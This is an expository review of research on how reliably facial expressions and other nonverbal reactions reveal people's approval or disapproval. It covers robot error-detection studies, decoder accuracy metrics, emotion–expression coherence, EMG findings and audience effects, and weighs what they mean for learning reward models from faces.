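# How accurately nonverbal reactions reveal approval and disapproval, and how much they vary between people

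## Nonverbal reactions as feedback, and how their reading is measured

A nonverbal reaction is a movement of the face, head or body, such as a smile, a frown or a nod, that follows or anticipates an event and isn't intended as an instruction. Psychologists study these reactions for what they reveal about feeling. Engineers would like to use them as feedback, so that a robot could use people's faces to detect whether they liked what it had just done, and learn from them without asking. Researchers have been trying to detect robot failures from users' responses for at least a decade, according to *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025). How well such feedback could work depends on how often people react visibly, how accurately a person or a program can read approval or disapproval from the reaction, and how much both of these vary with the person, the culture and who else is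 present.

### From a dropped box to a label

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, had 23 people teach a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta from a crate. Each participant guided the arm through the motion by hand, using one of two boxes. The robot then put that box in its place but dropped the other while carrying it. The researchers had programmed every movement in advance, including the drop, and the teaching had no effect on what the robot did.

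Suppose one of these people smiles as the box falls. The robot can learn from that smile only if several things go right. The person first forms an evaluation, which is their approval or disapproval of the event. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from a rating, a choice or a payoff (here a questionnaire, on which participants rated the severity of the drop at 4.9 out of 7 on average). The evaluation may or may not move the face of the sender, the person whose reaction is being read. If it does, a camera has to catch the movement. Stiber and colleagues used two cameras because their participants could move around the robot, and kept whichever view gave the more reliable picture of the face. A decoder, which can be a person or a program, then has to infer the evaluation from the movement. Its output is a label, such as "bad" or −1, attached to whatever the robot did just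 before.

Labels of this kind can train a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour by predicted human approval. Developers usually train reward models on explicit feedback, meaning evaluations people give on purpose, such as a button press, a rating or a choice between two outputs.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, built a system that learns a task from people's facial reactions and head movements. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned $6 for each passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' own pay rose and fell with its earnings, so the researchers knew how good or bad each event was for them. The researchers told participants only that they were recording reactions for research, and never asked anyone to teach.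 Software extracted facial movements and head motion from the video, and a neural network converted a few seconds of these into a probability for each of the three payoffs. In a further trial with new observers, the taxi used their reactions to update its estimate of which objects were worth hitting as it drove. Cui and colleagues saw the method as a complement to explicit teaching. It requires no extra effort from the person, but they expected it to provide less information in a given time and to be harder to interpret.

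### Where the chain fails

People sometimes show no visible reaction to an error they notice. All 23 participants in the pasta experiment reported seeing the error, and only two had no visible reaction. But a falling box is sudden and obvious, and the participants had just spent time training the robot. A slightly clumsy movement would probably produce weaker facial reactions. Faint reactions are also easy to miss. Cui and colleagues point out that many spontaneous expressions last under half a second and involve small muscle movements. Expression software, however, is usually trained on exaggerated or acted faces.

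A visible reaction can also be read as approval when it signals disapproval, or the reverse. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, found that people often smile when a robot gets something wrong. If someone smiles when a robot drops a box, a decoder that equates smiling with approval would reward the robot for dropping it. This does more damage than a blank face, which leaves the reward model unchanged.

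Some reactions are to something other than the behavior being judged. Two of the pasta participants kept reacting every time the robot picked anything up, even after a practice round meant to reduce the novelty. There are more distractions outside the laboratory. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, observed a coffee-making robot in a university hallway and recorded people smiling and talking in response to their companions, passers-by and their phones as well as to the robot. Even when the robot is the only thing to look at, timing can make it hard to tell which event caused a reaction. In the taxi study, reactions tended to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Some came early because an observer could see the taxi heading for a parked car and wince in anticipation. When events come every second or two, the same wince could be a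 response to any of several events.

Finally, people differ in how their faces show what they think of something. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on six emotions and concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. They also found that how people express these emotions varies substantially across cultures, situations, and individuals in the same situation, and that a scowl often has nothing to do with anger. People differ partly in expressivity, which is how often and how strongly they visibly react to a given feeling, and partly in which movements they make.

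Two numbers describe how much approval and disapproval a decoder can detect and read correctly. The visibility rate, v, is the share of evaluated events that produce a detectable reaction. The sign accuracy, c, is the share of detected reactions that the decoder reads correctly as approval or disapproval. If v is 0.3 and c is 0.7, a hundred events yield 30 detectable reactions, of which the decoder reads 21 correctly and 9 backwards. For the dropped box, v was 21 out of 23, or 0.91. When approval and disapproval are equally common, a c of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the decoder can learn less from each reaction as c gets closer to 0.5.

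Blank faces lower v, and misread smiles lower c. Stray reactions are more misleading, because they inflate v (the camera did detect something) while moving c towards chance. Average values of v and c don't show differences between people. If one sender smiles only at what she likes and another smiles only when things go wrong, a decoder that reads every smile as approval will be right about all of the first sender's smiles and none of the second's. If they smile equally often, its c is 0.5. After seeing a few examples in which each person's evaluation is known, the decoder could read both perfectly. Fitting the interpretation to one person in this way is called calibration.

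### Recording the face

The Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, is the standard way for researchers to describe facial movements without assuming what they mean. It breaks an expression down into numbered action units, each tied to particular muscles. Action unit 12, the main movement in a smile, is the raising of the lip corners by the zygomaticus major muscle. Action unit 4 is the lowering of the brow, mainly by the corrugator supercilii. A coder who records action unit 12 is not claiming that the person is happy.

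Trained people can code action units from video frame by frame, but most robot research uses software. OpenFace, a free program used in many of these studies, estimates which units are active in each frame and how strongly. A second program, the decoder, takes those estimates as input. In the pasta experiment, Stiber and colleagues logged 17 units three times a second and found that 16 of them differed in average intensity between reactions to the error and the rest of the recording. The exception was the brow lowerer, which most people would probably have picked as the clearest sign of displeasure. The comparison pooled thousands of moments from a small group, so it shows an average difference but gives little idea of how well any single moment can be classified.

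Facial electromyography (EMG) doesn't need a camera. The researcher tapes small electrodes to the skin over a muscle and records the electrical activity that accompanies its contraction. The usual sites are the zygomaticus major, whose activity tends to rise with pleasant feelings, and the corrugator, whose activity tends to rise with unpleasant ones. Together they indicate valence, which is where a feeling falls on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant. EMG can register contractions too weak to move the skin visibly, so an EMG response doesn't show whether an observer or a webcam would have noticed anything. Sensors on the face also take time to set up and can be physically and socially uncomfortable (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025, *Why the face?*), which rules them out for most everyday uses.

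### Scoring the decoder

Rare events cause trouble for any decoder, and a worked example with invented numbers shows how much. Let a robot make an error in 5% of the things it does. A displeased look follows 40% of its errors. Displeased looks also follow 10% of everything else, because people frown at the sun, at a message or in concentration. Out of 1,000 events, 50 are errors, and they draw 20 displeased looks. The other 950 events draw 95. The share of displeased looks that mark an error is then

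20 / (20 + 95) ≈ 0.17.

A displeased look is four times as likely after an error as after anything else, but about five in six of these looks are still false alarms. Making people more expressive would help only a little. If 80% of errors drew a displeased look, the share of displeased looks that follow an error would rise to 30%. Reducing the rate of displeased looks after anything else from 10% to 2% would raise that share to 51%. The same looks would be right far more often where errors were common, so c is not a fixed property of a face or a program.

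The detector in the pasta experiment had an easier task. Reactions to the drop took up about 3 of the 25 minutes of video, and the researchers trained and tested the detector on the 19 participants who had reacted in the expected way. It detected every drop but averaged 0.61 false alarms per trial, or roughly three for every five real detections.

Studies report decoders' performance in several units that are not interchangeable. The table applies six of them to the 1,000 invented events, using the rule that a displeased look means an error.

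| Measure | What it computes | This rule | Without skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all events labelled correctly | 87.5% | 95%, by never reporting an error |
| Hit rate | Share of the errors labelled as errors | 40% | 11.5%, the share of all events with a displeased look |
| Unbiased hit rate | Hit rate multiplied by the share of "error" labels that are right | 0.07 | 0.006 |
| Correlation | How closely two series rise and fall together, from −1 to 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
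| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a random error scores higher than a random other event, with ties counting half | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Macro F1 | Average over both classes of a score that combines misses and false alarms | 0.59 | 0.49, by never reporting an error |

The rule is less accurate than a program that ignores faces. A figure such as "70% correct" therefore means little unless we know how accurate guessing would be. Guessing is right 50% of the time when there are two equally common answers, and about 17% of the time when there are six. When some answers are more common than others, always giving the most common answer can be right much more than 50% of the time.

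In *On measuring performance in category judgment studies of nonverbal behavior*, Wagner (1993) reviewed the papers published between 1979 and 1991 that reported results separately for each category. Almost all of them used an unsuitable accuracy measure, a wrong chance level or a misapplied statistical test. He proposed the unbiased hit rate, which multiplies a judge's hit rate for a category by the proportion of her answers in that category that are correct. Suppose a judge sees 40 clips, 10 of which show disapproval, and answers "disapproval" every time. Her hit rate for disapproval is 100%, but only a quarter of her answers are right, so her unbiased hit rate is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. A low value does not show whether the judge missed many cases of disapproval or reported it where there was none.

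Correlation suits evaluations on a scale, for instance when a viewer rates 30 film clips and a program measures how strongly she smiled at each. A high correlation across one viewer's clips means that she smiles more at clips she likes more. Researchers can also correlate smiles and ratings across many viewers of one clip, but a high correlation there means that the people who smiled more also liked the clip more, which does not guarantee that any one viewer's smiles follow her liking from clip to clip.

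The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve applies to decoders that give each event a score instead of a yes or no. If two disliked events score 0.9 and 0.4 and two liked ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the disliked event has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings, so the area is 0.75. The area does not depend on how common errors are. If half of the robot's actions were errors, the rule in the table would still have an area of 0.65, but the share of displeased looks that marked an error would rise from 17% to 80%. A decoder with a respectable area can therefore still produce many false alarms when errors are rare.

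Parreira and colleagues filmed people watching videos with and without mishaps, then trained programs to tell from the OpenFace measurements which kind a viewer was watching. Their best program reached a macro F1 of 0.535 on people who were not in its training data, compared with 0.782 for one fitted to a small sample of the viewer's own data. F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the share of positive labels that are right, and the macro version gives rare and common classes equal weight. Accuracy on new people was 60.6%, less than three points above what a program would score by always answering "no mishap", since about 58% of the frames came from videos without one.

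Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Cui and colleagues used it to test whether a decoder could infer from a viewer's face that passengers were worth more than roadblocks, and roadblocks more than parked cars. A decoder that put passengers first but reversed the other two would get two of the three pairs right, for a tau of 1/3. With three objects, tau can only be 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1, and guessing gives a positive value half the time. A single viewer's result is therefore weak evidence, so the decoder has to be judged on the average over many viewers.

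## Laboratory recordings of people watching alone

Researchers can most easily measure how often feelings show on the face in a laboratory where one person watches something alone. Nobody else is there to smile at, and usually only one thing is happening, so it's clear what a reaction is about. Landis pioneered the method in 1924. The researcher induces a feeling with a film clip, a slide, a smell or a staged surprise, and participants rate what they felt, which shows whether the induction worked. A camera or electrodes record the facial movements. The researcher calculates how closely these movements correspond to the ratings, a relationship psychologists call coherence.

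Many of these experiments test Paul Ekman's affect program theory, which holds that each of a few basic emotions triggers its own facial pattern unless the person suppresses it. The theory predicts that happiness raises the lip corners, surprise raises the eyebrows, widens the eyes and drops the jaw, and disgust wrinkles the nose and raises the upper lip. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reviewed the laboratory evidence on adults and a few studies of older children. Not all of the participants were alone, because some experiments required a second person, for instance to tickle the participant or to cheat at a game.

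Researchers report coherence as a correlation across people, as a correlation within each person over many events, or as the share of people who make the predicted movement when a single event happens. That share is the closest these experiments come to the visibility rate, v, but it counts only the movements the theory predicts, so someone who frowns at a disgusting smell without wrinkling her nose counts as showing nothing. It also includes people who would have made the movement even without the event.

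### Which feelings show

The table gives results from experiments in the review by Reisenzein and colleagues.

| Feeling | Event | Participants who made the predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | A joke | 57% smiled, and 23% smiled with raised cheeks |
| Amusement | An unexpected funny event | 90% smiled or laughed |
| Amusement | A clowning experimenter | 100% smiled with raised cheeks |
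| Surprise | A sudden change in sights and sounds after many trials without one | At most 25% made any of the three movements |
| Surprise | Leaving the laboratory and finding a strange new room | 21–33%, depending on the movement and the condition |
| Disgust | A scene in a horror film | 36% wrinkled their noses, and none raised their upper lips |
| Disgust | Faecal and fishy smells (children aged 5 to 12) | Up to 37% |
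| Fear | A frightening film | 18% made at least one movement, and none showed the full pattern |
| Anger | A peer who cheated at a game (second graders) | 4% |

Amusement was the only feeling that most people showed in these recordings. About 60% of the smiles at jokes lacked raised cheeks, so a decoder would have discarded them if it counted only Duchenne smiles, the raised-cheek smiles that many researchers treat as the mark of real enjoyment.

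Surprise rarely produced the full stereotypical expression. Across the experiments, between 0% and 7.6% of participants made all three predicted movements. Single movements were most common in two experiments. In a computer game in which enemies suddenly appeared, 53% of surprised players opened their mouths, and in a product test, up to half of participants raised their eyebrows. Reisenzein and colleagues suspect that some of these people were deliberately making faces to communicate doubt, appreciation or dismay.

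Some of the other published percentages overstate how often viewers react to a given moment, because when a film contains several disgusting moments, researchers often count a viewer as expressive if she reacts to any of them. Ekman and colleagues (1980) found that 37% of viewers showed a sign of disgust at a film about workshop accidents, but the share who reacted to any given moment was probably lower and can't have been higher. The horror film result in the table avoids this problem because the researchers looked at a specific scene and at the 22 people who had felt mainly disgust during it, eight of whom wrinkled their noses.

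Correlations within a person show the same difference. In seven studies of amusement, the average correlation between how funny people found something and how much they smiled ranged from .56 to .73. For other pleasant feelings, such as the pleasure of looking at attractive pictures, it ranged from .04 to .36. A smile is therefore a much better guide to how funny someone finds something than to how pleasant they find it. People often smile at a robot's mistakes, so a robot that learns from smiles may mistake amusement for approval.

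### The pooled figures and the dispute over them

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise in three random-effects meta-analyses, which allow the true effect to differ between studies. The first included only studies that used the Facial Action Coding System to identify the full predicted expression, and the average co-occurrence of emotion and expression was .13. The second added partial expressions and other coding systems, which raised the average to .23. In the third, the correlation between how strongly people reported feeling an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression averaged .30. Overall, the association was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. The results also differed between samples, which Durán and Fernández-Dols took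 as a sign that facial expressions need a more complex explanation.

Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) cite similar pooled figures in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. They cite a co-occurrence of .22 and a correlation of .31, from 131 effect sizes in 76 studies with 4,487 participants, and describe the co-occurrence as the proportion of emotional experiences in which the expression appeared. On that reading, the full expression accompanied the emotion about one time in eight, and at least part of it appeared a little less than one time in four. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions don't reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

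Witkower, Rule and Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They pointed out that the association is 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. They thought the true association was even larger, because Durán and Fernández-Dols had excluded designs that follow the same person across several events and left studies of amusement out of their main analyses of happiness.

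The objection about design is sound in principle. If an expressive person and a reserved person feel equally disgusted, their faces will differ, which lowers the correlation across people even when each person's face closely follows her own feelings. Reisenzein and colleagues, who are sceptical about coherence, also regard the within-person correlation as the most informative measure. But outside amusement, the within-person correlations in their review are mostly no higher than the pooled .30. The averages were .20 to .35 for video-coded disgust, .19 for imagined anger and about .1 for imagined fear, though one study of surprise found .46. Adding within-person studies would therefore probably raise the pooled average mainly by bringing in amusement, which is a poor stand-in for approval.

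One striking exception is Mauss and colleagues (2005), who asked people to rate their sadness continuously during a film while observers rated the sadness in their faces. The two ratings correlated at .74. Reisenzein and colleagues advise caution, because the film showed a woman crying and viewers may have been copying her face. The observers could also have picked up other cues, such as a lowered head. Mimicry would also be a problem for a system that used viewers' faces as feedback on a film, since a viewer could be copying an actor's sad face regardless of how much they liked the film.

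The two sides also use different standards. An association can be large by the standards of social psychology and still leave most events without a visible reaction. Suppose someone watches 100 disgusting clips and 100 harmless ones, and wrinkles her nose at 23 of the disgusting clips and 3 of the harmless ones. The correlation between disgust and nose-wrinkling is .30. She is almost eight times as likely to wrinkle her nose at a disgusting clip, a difference no researcher would attribute to chance, but she still doesn't wrinkle it at 77 of them.

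These invented numbers match the pooled figures, but someone whose face reacts very differently can produce the same correlation of .30. For example, a second person might make a displeased face at 65 of the disgusting clips and 35 of the harmless ones.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Displeased looks at disgusting clips | 23 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Displeased looks at harmless clips | 3 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
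| Correlation | .30 | .30 |
| Share of all clips that produce a look | 13% | 50% |
| Share of looks that follow a disgusting clip | 88% | 65% |

The first person rarely reacts, but a decoder can usually trust those reactions. The second reacts to half of the clips and misleads the decoder about a third of the time. A published correlation doesn't show which kind of person is typical, so we can't get both v and the sign accuracy, c, from it.

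In a more recent experiment, *The emotion–facial expression link*, Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) used 232 videos of people who had taken part in an emotion-inducing task. They found only weak consistency between the feelings people reported and what their faces displayed.

### Whether an expression can diagnose an emotion

Barrett and colleagues asked whether facial expressions are dependable enough for someone to infer an emotion from them. They concluded that variation between people and situations limits the reliability of expressions, and that expressions lack specificity, because the same movement can accompany different emotions. Researchers also haven't documented the effects of context and culture well enough to show how far any result generalizes.

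Le Mau and colleagues, including Barrett, used a scale on which an expression is strongly reliable if it appears in at least 70% of cases of an emotion, moderately reliable from 40% and weakly reliable from 20%. The pooled figure for partial expressions, 23%, is near the bottom of the weak range, and the 13% for full expressions is below it. Their own study used 604 photographs of professional actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. The actors scowled in about 30% of the angry scenes, and half of their scowls were in scenes that weren't about anger. This shows that skilled performers often portray anger without a scowl, but it is weak evidence about someone watching a film alone, because actors posing for a photographer are trying to convey a feeling.

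Defenders of basic emotion theory object that critics have tested too narrow a version of it. *Mapping the Passions* (Cowen, Sauter and colleagues, 2019), a response published alongside the review by Barrett and colleagues, argues that the debate has relied too heavily on six emotions and their supposed facial patterns. Cowen and colleagues count more than 20 emotions that people express with the voice and body as well as the face, according to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the two articles. In *What Basic Emotion Theory Really Says*, Keltner, Tracy and colleagues (2019) made a similar complaint about other critics and also accused them of relying too much on single "critical tests".

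In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, the defenders Keltner and Cordaro also conceded that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and pointed to signals such as vocalizations, head movements and touch. If they are right, a robot with a microphone could detect feelings that a camera aimed at the face would miss. But this doesn't make the face more informative, and a person watching a screen alone may have little reason to make a sound.

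A more important objection for feedback is that a movement that fails as a sign of one emotion might still work as a sign of displeasure. That would be enough for a reward model, which doesn't have to distinguish anger from fear. The brow lowerer, action unit 4, is the obvious candidate. Reisenzein and colleagues report that it was the predicted movement people made most often in sadness, anger and fear. In Miener's 2007 experiments with disgusting pictures and objects, it was the most common facial reaction of all, even though the theory predicts movements of the nose and upper lip for disgust. A researcher who looked only for the predicted disgust face would have counted many of these frowns as failures. The share of unpleasant events that produce some sign of displeasure could therefore be well above the pooled 13% or 23%.

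But people also lower their brows when they are surprised or thinking hard. Reisenzein and colleagues list mental effort, unpleasant feeling and the sense that something is blocking a goal as possible causes of the movement. This may partly explain why brow lowering was the only movement that did not distinguish reactions to the dropped box in the pasta experiment.

### Why so many faces stay still

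Reisenzein and colleagues doubt that the experiments measured faces or feelings badly, because researchers using much the same procedures found high coherence for amusement. Bad measurement should have hidden smiles as well.

They also doubt that weak feelings are the general explanation. Some experiments used strong stimuli, including live mealworms, a dead cockroach and animals that phobic participants feared, and still got few of the predicted expressions, while moderate amusement was enough to make people smile. Direct tests found that facial expressions matched feelings better as the feelings grew stronger for amusement, but not for surprise or sadness. Similarly, when Le Mau and colleagues kept only the 444 most intense scenarios in the study of actors, the actors' poses matched the predicted expressions no better than before.

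In some cases, though, the intensity of an emotion does seem to affect whether it shows. When people with a spider phobia approached a spider, 33% of a highly distressed group showed at least part of the fear expression, compared with 6% of a mildly distressed group. For disgust, the figures were 26% and 11%. This is only one study, and the two groups were different people, but it's a reason to be careful about applying results from strong stimuli to mild ones.

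Another possibility is that people hide what they feel. Display rules, the learned norms about which feelings to show and to whom, could explain a blank face in company. They explain less convincingly why coherence between feeling and expression was also usually low when people were alone, except for amusement. Even smiling alone may not be a pure sign of feeling. Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that people may smile at jokes when alone because humour is inherently social, and Alan Fridlund has argued that solitary viewers smile for an imagined audience.

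Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that the theory may be missing a condition. An emotion might produce an expression only if the person isn't suppressing it and some further factor, X, is also present. Researchers have looked for X only in surprise. They have tried making the event more complex, longer, more pleasant or unpleasant, more relevant to the person's goals and more novel, and have also used events that demand a quick look or fill the whole visual field, but none of these was the missing condition. If nobody knows why one surprised person raises her eyebrows and another keeps still, a learning system can't safely treat a blank face as evidence that an event was unimportant.

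### What electrodes detect

Facial EMG can show whether the muscles in a seemingly blank face are active. Researchers usually show people a long series of pictures from the International Affective Picture System, a standard set that ranges from pleasant to unpleasant. Participants rate each picture, and the researchers correlate each person's ratings with the activity in their facial muscles. Larsen, Norris and Cacioppo (2003) did this with pictures, sounds and words, and found that activity in the brow muscle tracked unpleasantness slightly more closely than activity in the cheek muscle tracked pleasantness.

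To give a sense of what such correlations mean, suppose a program has to guess which of two pictures a person liked more, and always chooses the one with more cheek activity. If ratings and muscle activity together follow a bell-shaped (bivariate normal) distribution, the chance of a correct guess is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For r = .30, this is 0.60. Faces that often stay completely still don't fit the assumption well, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide. The correlations come from the review by Reisenzein and colleagues, who estimated Larsen's from published plots.

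| What people rated | Measure of the face | Average correlation within a person | Pairs guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funniness of jokes and cartoons | Smiles coded with the Facial Action Coding System | .71 | 75% |
| Funniness of jokes | Cheek EMG | .56 and .63 | 69% and 72% |
| Pleasantness of pictures | Cheek EMG | About .30 | 60% |
| Unpleasantness of pictures | Brow EMG | About .35 | 61% |
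| Pleasantness of sounds | Cheek EMG | About .20 | 56% |
| Unpleasantness of sounds | Brow EMG | About .25 | 58% |
| Pleasantness or unpleasantness of words | Cheek or brow EMG | About .10 | 53% |

Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Muscle activity therefore provides some information about mild, private reactions to pictures, but little about the reaction to any single picture. With words, a single comparison provides almost no information.

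The brow correlation covers the whole scale, so it reflects both lower activity during pleasant pictures and higher activity during unpleasant ones. When neither level of activity moves the skin, a camera would record the same still forehead for both kinds of picture, so these correlations shouldn't be read as estimates of v.

The averages also obscure a large difference between men and women. Lang and colleagues (1993) found that cheek activity correlated with the pleasantness of pictures at .36 in women but only .04 in men. Brow activity correlated with unpleasantness at .29 in women and .40 in men. By the formula above, a program that used only cheek activity would be correct for 62% of pairs with the average woman and 51% with the average man. Using the brow instead would raise the men's figure to 63%. A rule that works for one group could therefore fail for another, although Larsen and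 colleagues' results combine the sexes and so can't confirm the difference.

More sensitive measurement doesn't necessarily mean higher coherence. Reisenzein and colleagues found that correlations are typically lower with EMG than with coding of visible expressions, probably because EMG is less specific to the expression of interest. In one of Miener's disgust experiments, an index that coders derived from video correlated with reported disgust at .20, while EMG over the muscle that raises the upper lip and wrinkles the nose correlated at .04. Both correlations are low. This comparison used human coders, whereas software can misread movements that a trained person would catch. Le Mau and colleagues had to code their photographs by hand after certified coders found that the available programs systematically got certain action units wrong.

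### Feelings are not verdicts

These experiments mostly measure what people feel, but a robot needs to detect what they think of its behaviour, which can be different. Someone may feel disgust throughout a horror film and love it, or feel sad at the end of a drama because it was well made. A system that treated the disgust or sadness as disapproval would learn to avoid films that the viewer had chosen and enjoyed.

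People can also disapprove while feeling almost nothing. A person who notices that a robot has put a cup on the wrong shelf may want it to do something else without being sad, angry or disgusted. The experiments have no category for this. Ratings of funniness come closest to feedback because the participant is judging the joke itself, and coherence is high for these ratings. But jokes, unlike most things a robot does, are meant to provoke a facial reaction such as laughter.

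Most everyday evaluations are also much milder than the feelings the strongest of these experiments induce. The pictures, sounds and words provide some evidence about weaker reactions, but participants have no stake in them and can't do anything about them. A person waiting for a robot to bring her a drink has a stake, and she may react more strongly to a small mistake than to an unpleasant photograph. She may also speak, which moves the same muscles. When researchers coded people's faces as they talked about their most anxious experience, the most frequent sign of fear was a stretched mouth, which Reisenzein and colleagues note could have been part of talking.

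## Experiments on who else is watching

People who watch something alone may react differently from people who watch it with a friend, even if they all like it equally. Psychologists call this an audience effect, a change in someone's reactions caused by the real or imagined presence of others. It's a problem for a system that learns from faces, because the visibility rate could change when somebody walks into the room, even if nobody's opinion of the system has changed.

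Researchers measure an audience effect by showing everyone the same thing and varying who, if anyone, is with them. Jiang (2014), in *Measuring Facial Expression and Emotional Experience under Diverse Social Context*, had people watch sad film clips alone, with a stranger or with a friend. Researchers also need to ask participants what they felt, because a friend might make a film more enjoyable, and any extra smiles would then reflect that enjoyment.

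### Smiling for a friend in another room

By 1991 there was already evidence that company affects the faces people make when they taste food, feel pain, hear jokes or knock down bowling pins. Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, tested whether the company has to be in the room. He showed 64 undergraduates a 13-minute tape of babies, a dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch, under four conditions with 16 people in each:

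- Some came to the laboratory alone and watched alone.
- Some brought a friend but watched alone, believing that the friend was taking psychological tests down the hall.
- Some brought a friend but watched alone, believing that the friend was watching the same tape in another room.
- Some sat next to their friend and watched together. Fridlund told them not to talk or look at each other.

A coin toss decided which of the two friends Fridlund would record. The friends who had supposedly gone down the hall were in the control room, where they could follow the experiment.

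Fridlund recorded smiling with electrodes over both cheeks and used another over the brow as a control. To stop people thinking about their faces, he stuck dummy electrodes on their heads and hands and said he was measuring brain waves, heart rate and sweat. When he asked them afterwards to guess what the experiment was about, five mentioned smiling, laughing or movements, but nobody guessed that it was about having company.

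The table shows the average for each condition. Fridlund analysed the logarithms of the electrical activity, which are converted back to microvolts here.

| Condition | Left cheek | Right cheek | Brow | Reported happiness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came alone | 14.8 | 20.2 | 3.6 | 58.1 |
| Friend supposedly taking tests | 18.2 | 19.7 | 5.8 | 60.8 |
| Friend supposedly watching elsewhere | 26.6 | 26.1 | 4.9 | 53.6 |
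| Friend alongside | 27.4 | 26.8 | 3.5 | 65.4 |

People who thought a friend was watching the same tape elsewhere were as alone as those who had come without a friend, but activity was 80% higher over their left cheeks and 29% higher over their right. It was almost as high as in people with a friend beside them. Fridlund took the lower levels in the table to mean weak but visible smiles and the higher ones to mean moderate to strong smiles. The people who believed a friend was watching elsewhere gave the lowest happiness ratings (though the differences could easily be chance), so extra happiness doesn't explain their extra smiling. They also can't have been copying a friend's smile, because the friend wasn't there.

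Some of Fridlund's other conclusions are less secure. He argued that smiling rose steadily as the situation became more social, but smiling was not clearly higher when a friend was supposedly taking tests than when there was no friend, and activity over the right cheek was slightly lower. Smiling was also not clearly higher when a friend was watching the tape elsewhere than when the friend was taking tests. Fridlund was cautious about both comparisons. He also used one-tailed tests for most of the comparisons of smiling, which are easier to pass because they count only differences in the expected direction.

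Fridlund found no significant relationship between how happy people said they were and how much they smiled, but the experiment could have missed one. He compared different people, each of whom gave a single happiness rating for the whole tape, so differences in expressivity could have hidden a real link. His test statistics imply that happiness shared about 5% of its variance with cheek activity, compared with about 16% for the viewing condition. The 5% corresponds to a correlation of about .22, which isn't far below the pooled figure of .30 from laboratory studies of other emotions. If the true correlation was .30, a test on the 16 people in one condition would detect it only about one time in five. The experiment is good evidence that an audience affects smiling, but as Fridlund himself wrote, the results do not exclude a role for emotion.

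Most people wouldn't have predicted the effect of the absent friend. Fridlund described the experiment to 24 other undergraduates and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how much people would smile in each condition. Their average ratings were 66 for people who came alone, 73 for those with a friend watching elsewhere and 85 for those with a friend alongside. They also expected happiness to rise along with smiling. "Naturally, happier people smile more," one of them wrote. An engineer with the same intuition would probably interpret the extra smiles as greater approval.

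### When company hides a reaction

Fridlund used only a pleasant tape and only friends as companions. Hess, Banse and Kappas (1995), in *The Intensity of Facial Expression is Determined by Underlying Affective State and Social Situation*, varied how funny the material was, how social the situation was and how well the participant knew the audience. They found that none of these was enough on its own to predict how strongly people's faces reacted, because the effect of each depended on the others. A decoder therefore can't correct for company with a fixed adjustment, such as 50% more smiling whenever a second person is in view. It would also have to account for who that person is and how funny the event was.

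Company can also make people less expressive. Lee and Wagner (2002) asked people to talk about good and bad experiences, either alone or with a stranger. With the stranger, people showed more positive expressions when talking about good experiences and fewer negative ones when talking about bad experiences, as Heesen, Szenteczki and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions*. Jakobs, Manstead and Fischer (2001) similarly found that people watching sad films showed less sadness in company than alone.

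An invented example shows why this matters for feedback. Suppose a woman watches a robot do ten things she likes and ten things she dislikes. When she is alone, she smiles at three of the things she likes and frowns at three of those she dislikes. With a stranger beside her, she smiles at six and frowns at one. All her reactions match her opinions, so the sign accuracy, c, is 1 in both cases. The visibility rate, v, rises only from 30% to 35%. But if a system scored the robot by subtracting frowns from smiles, the robot's score would rise from 0 to 5, even though she likes its behaviour no better.

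Heesen and colleagues tested whether being with someone affects the whole face equally. They recorded 80 people in the UK by webcam as they watched amusing, frightening and neutral film scenes, either alone or next to a friend, relative or partner. The face-tracking program OpenFace measured 18 facial movements, and the researchers coded hand gestures themselves. The table gives the average intensity of the facial movements, on a scale up to 5, and the share of viewings in which people made a gesture.

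| Scene | Facial movement, alone | Facial movement, in company | Gestures, alone | Gestures, in company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.18 | 0.20 | 3% | 10% |
| Amusing | 0.27 | 0.30 | 17% | 29% |
| Frightening | 0.22 | 0.25 | 19% | 35% |

Company made little difference to overall facial movement. The researchers estimated an 89% probability that it increased movement, which they didn't regard as robust. But the pattern was clearer for individual movements. Several movements of the mouth, cheeks and jaw, including the raised lip corners of a smile, were stronger or more frequent in company. Movements of the brows and eyelids changed less, and people blinked more intensely when alone.

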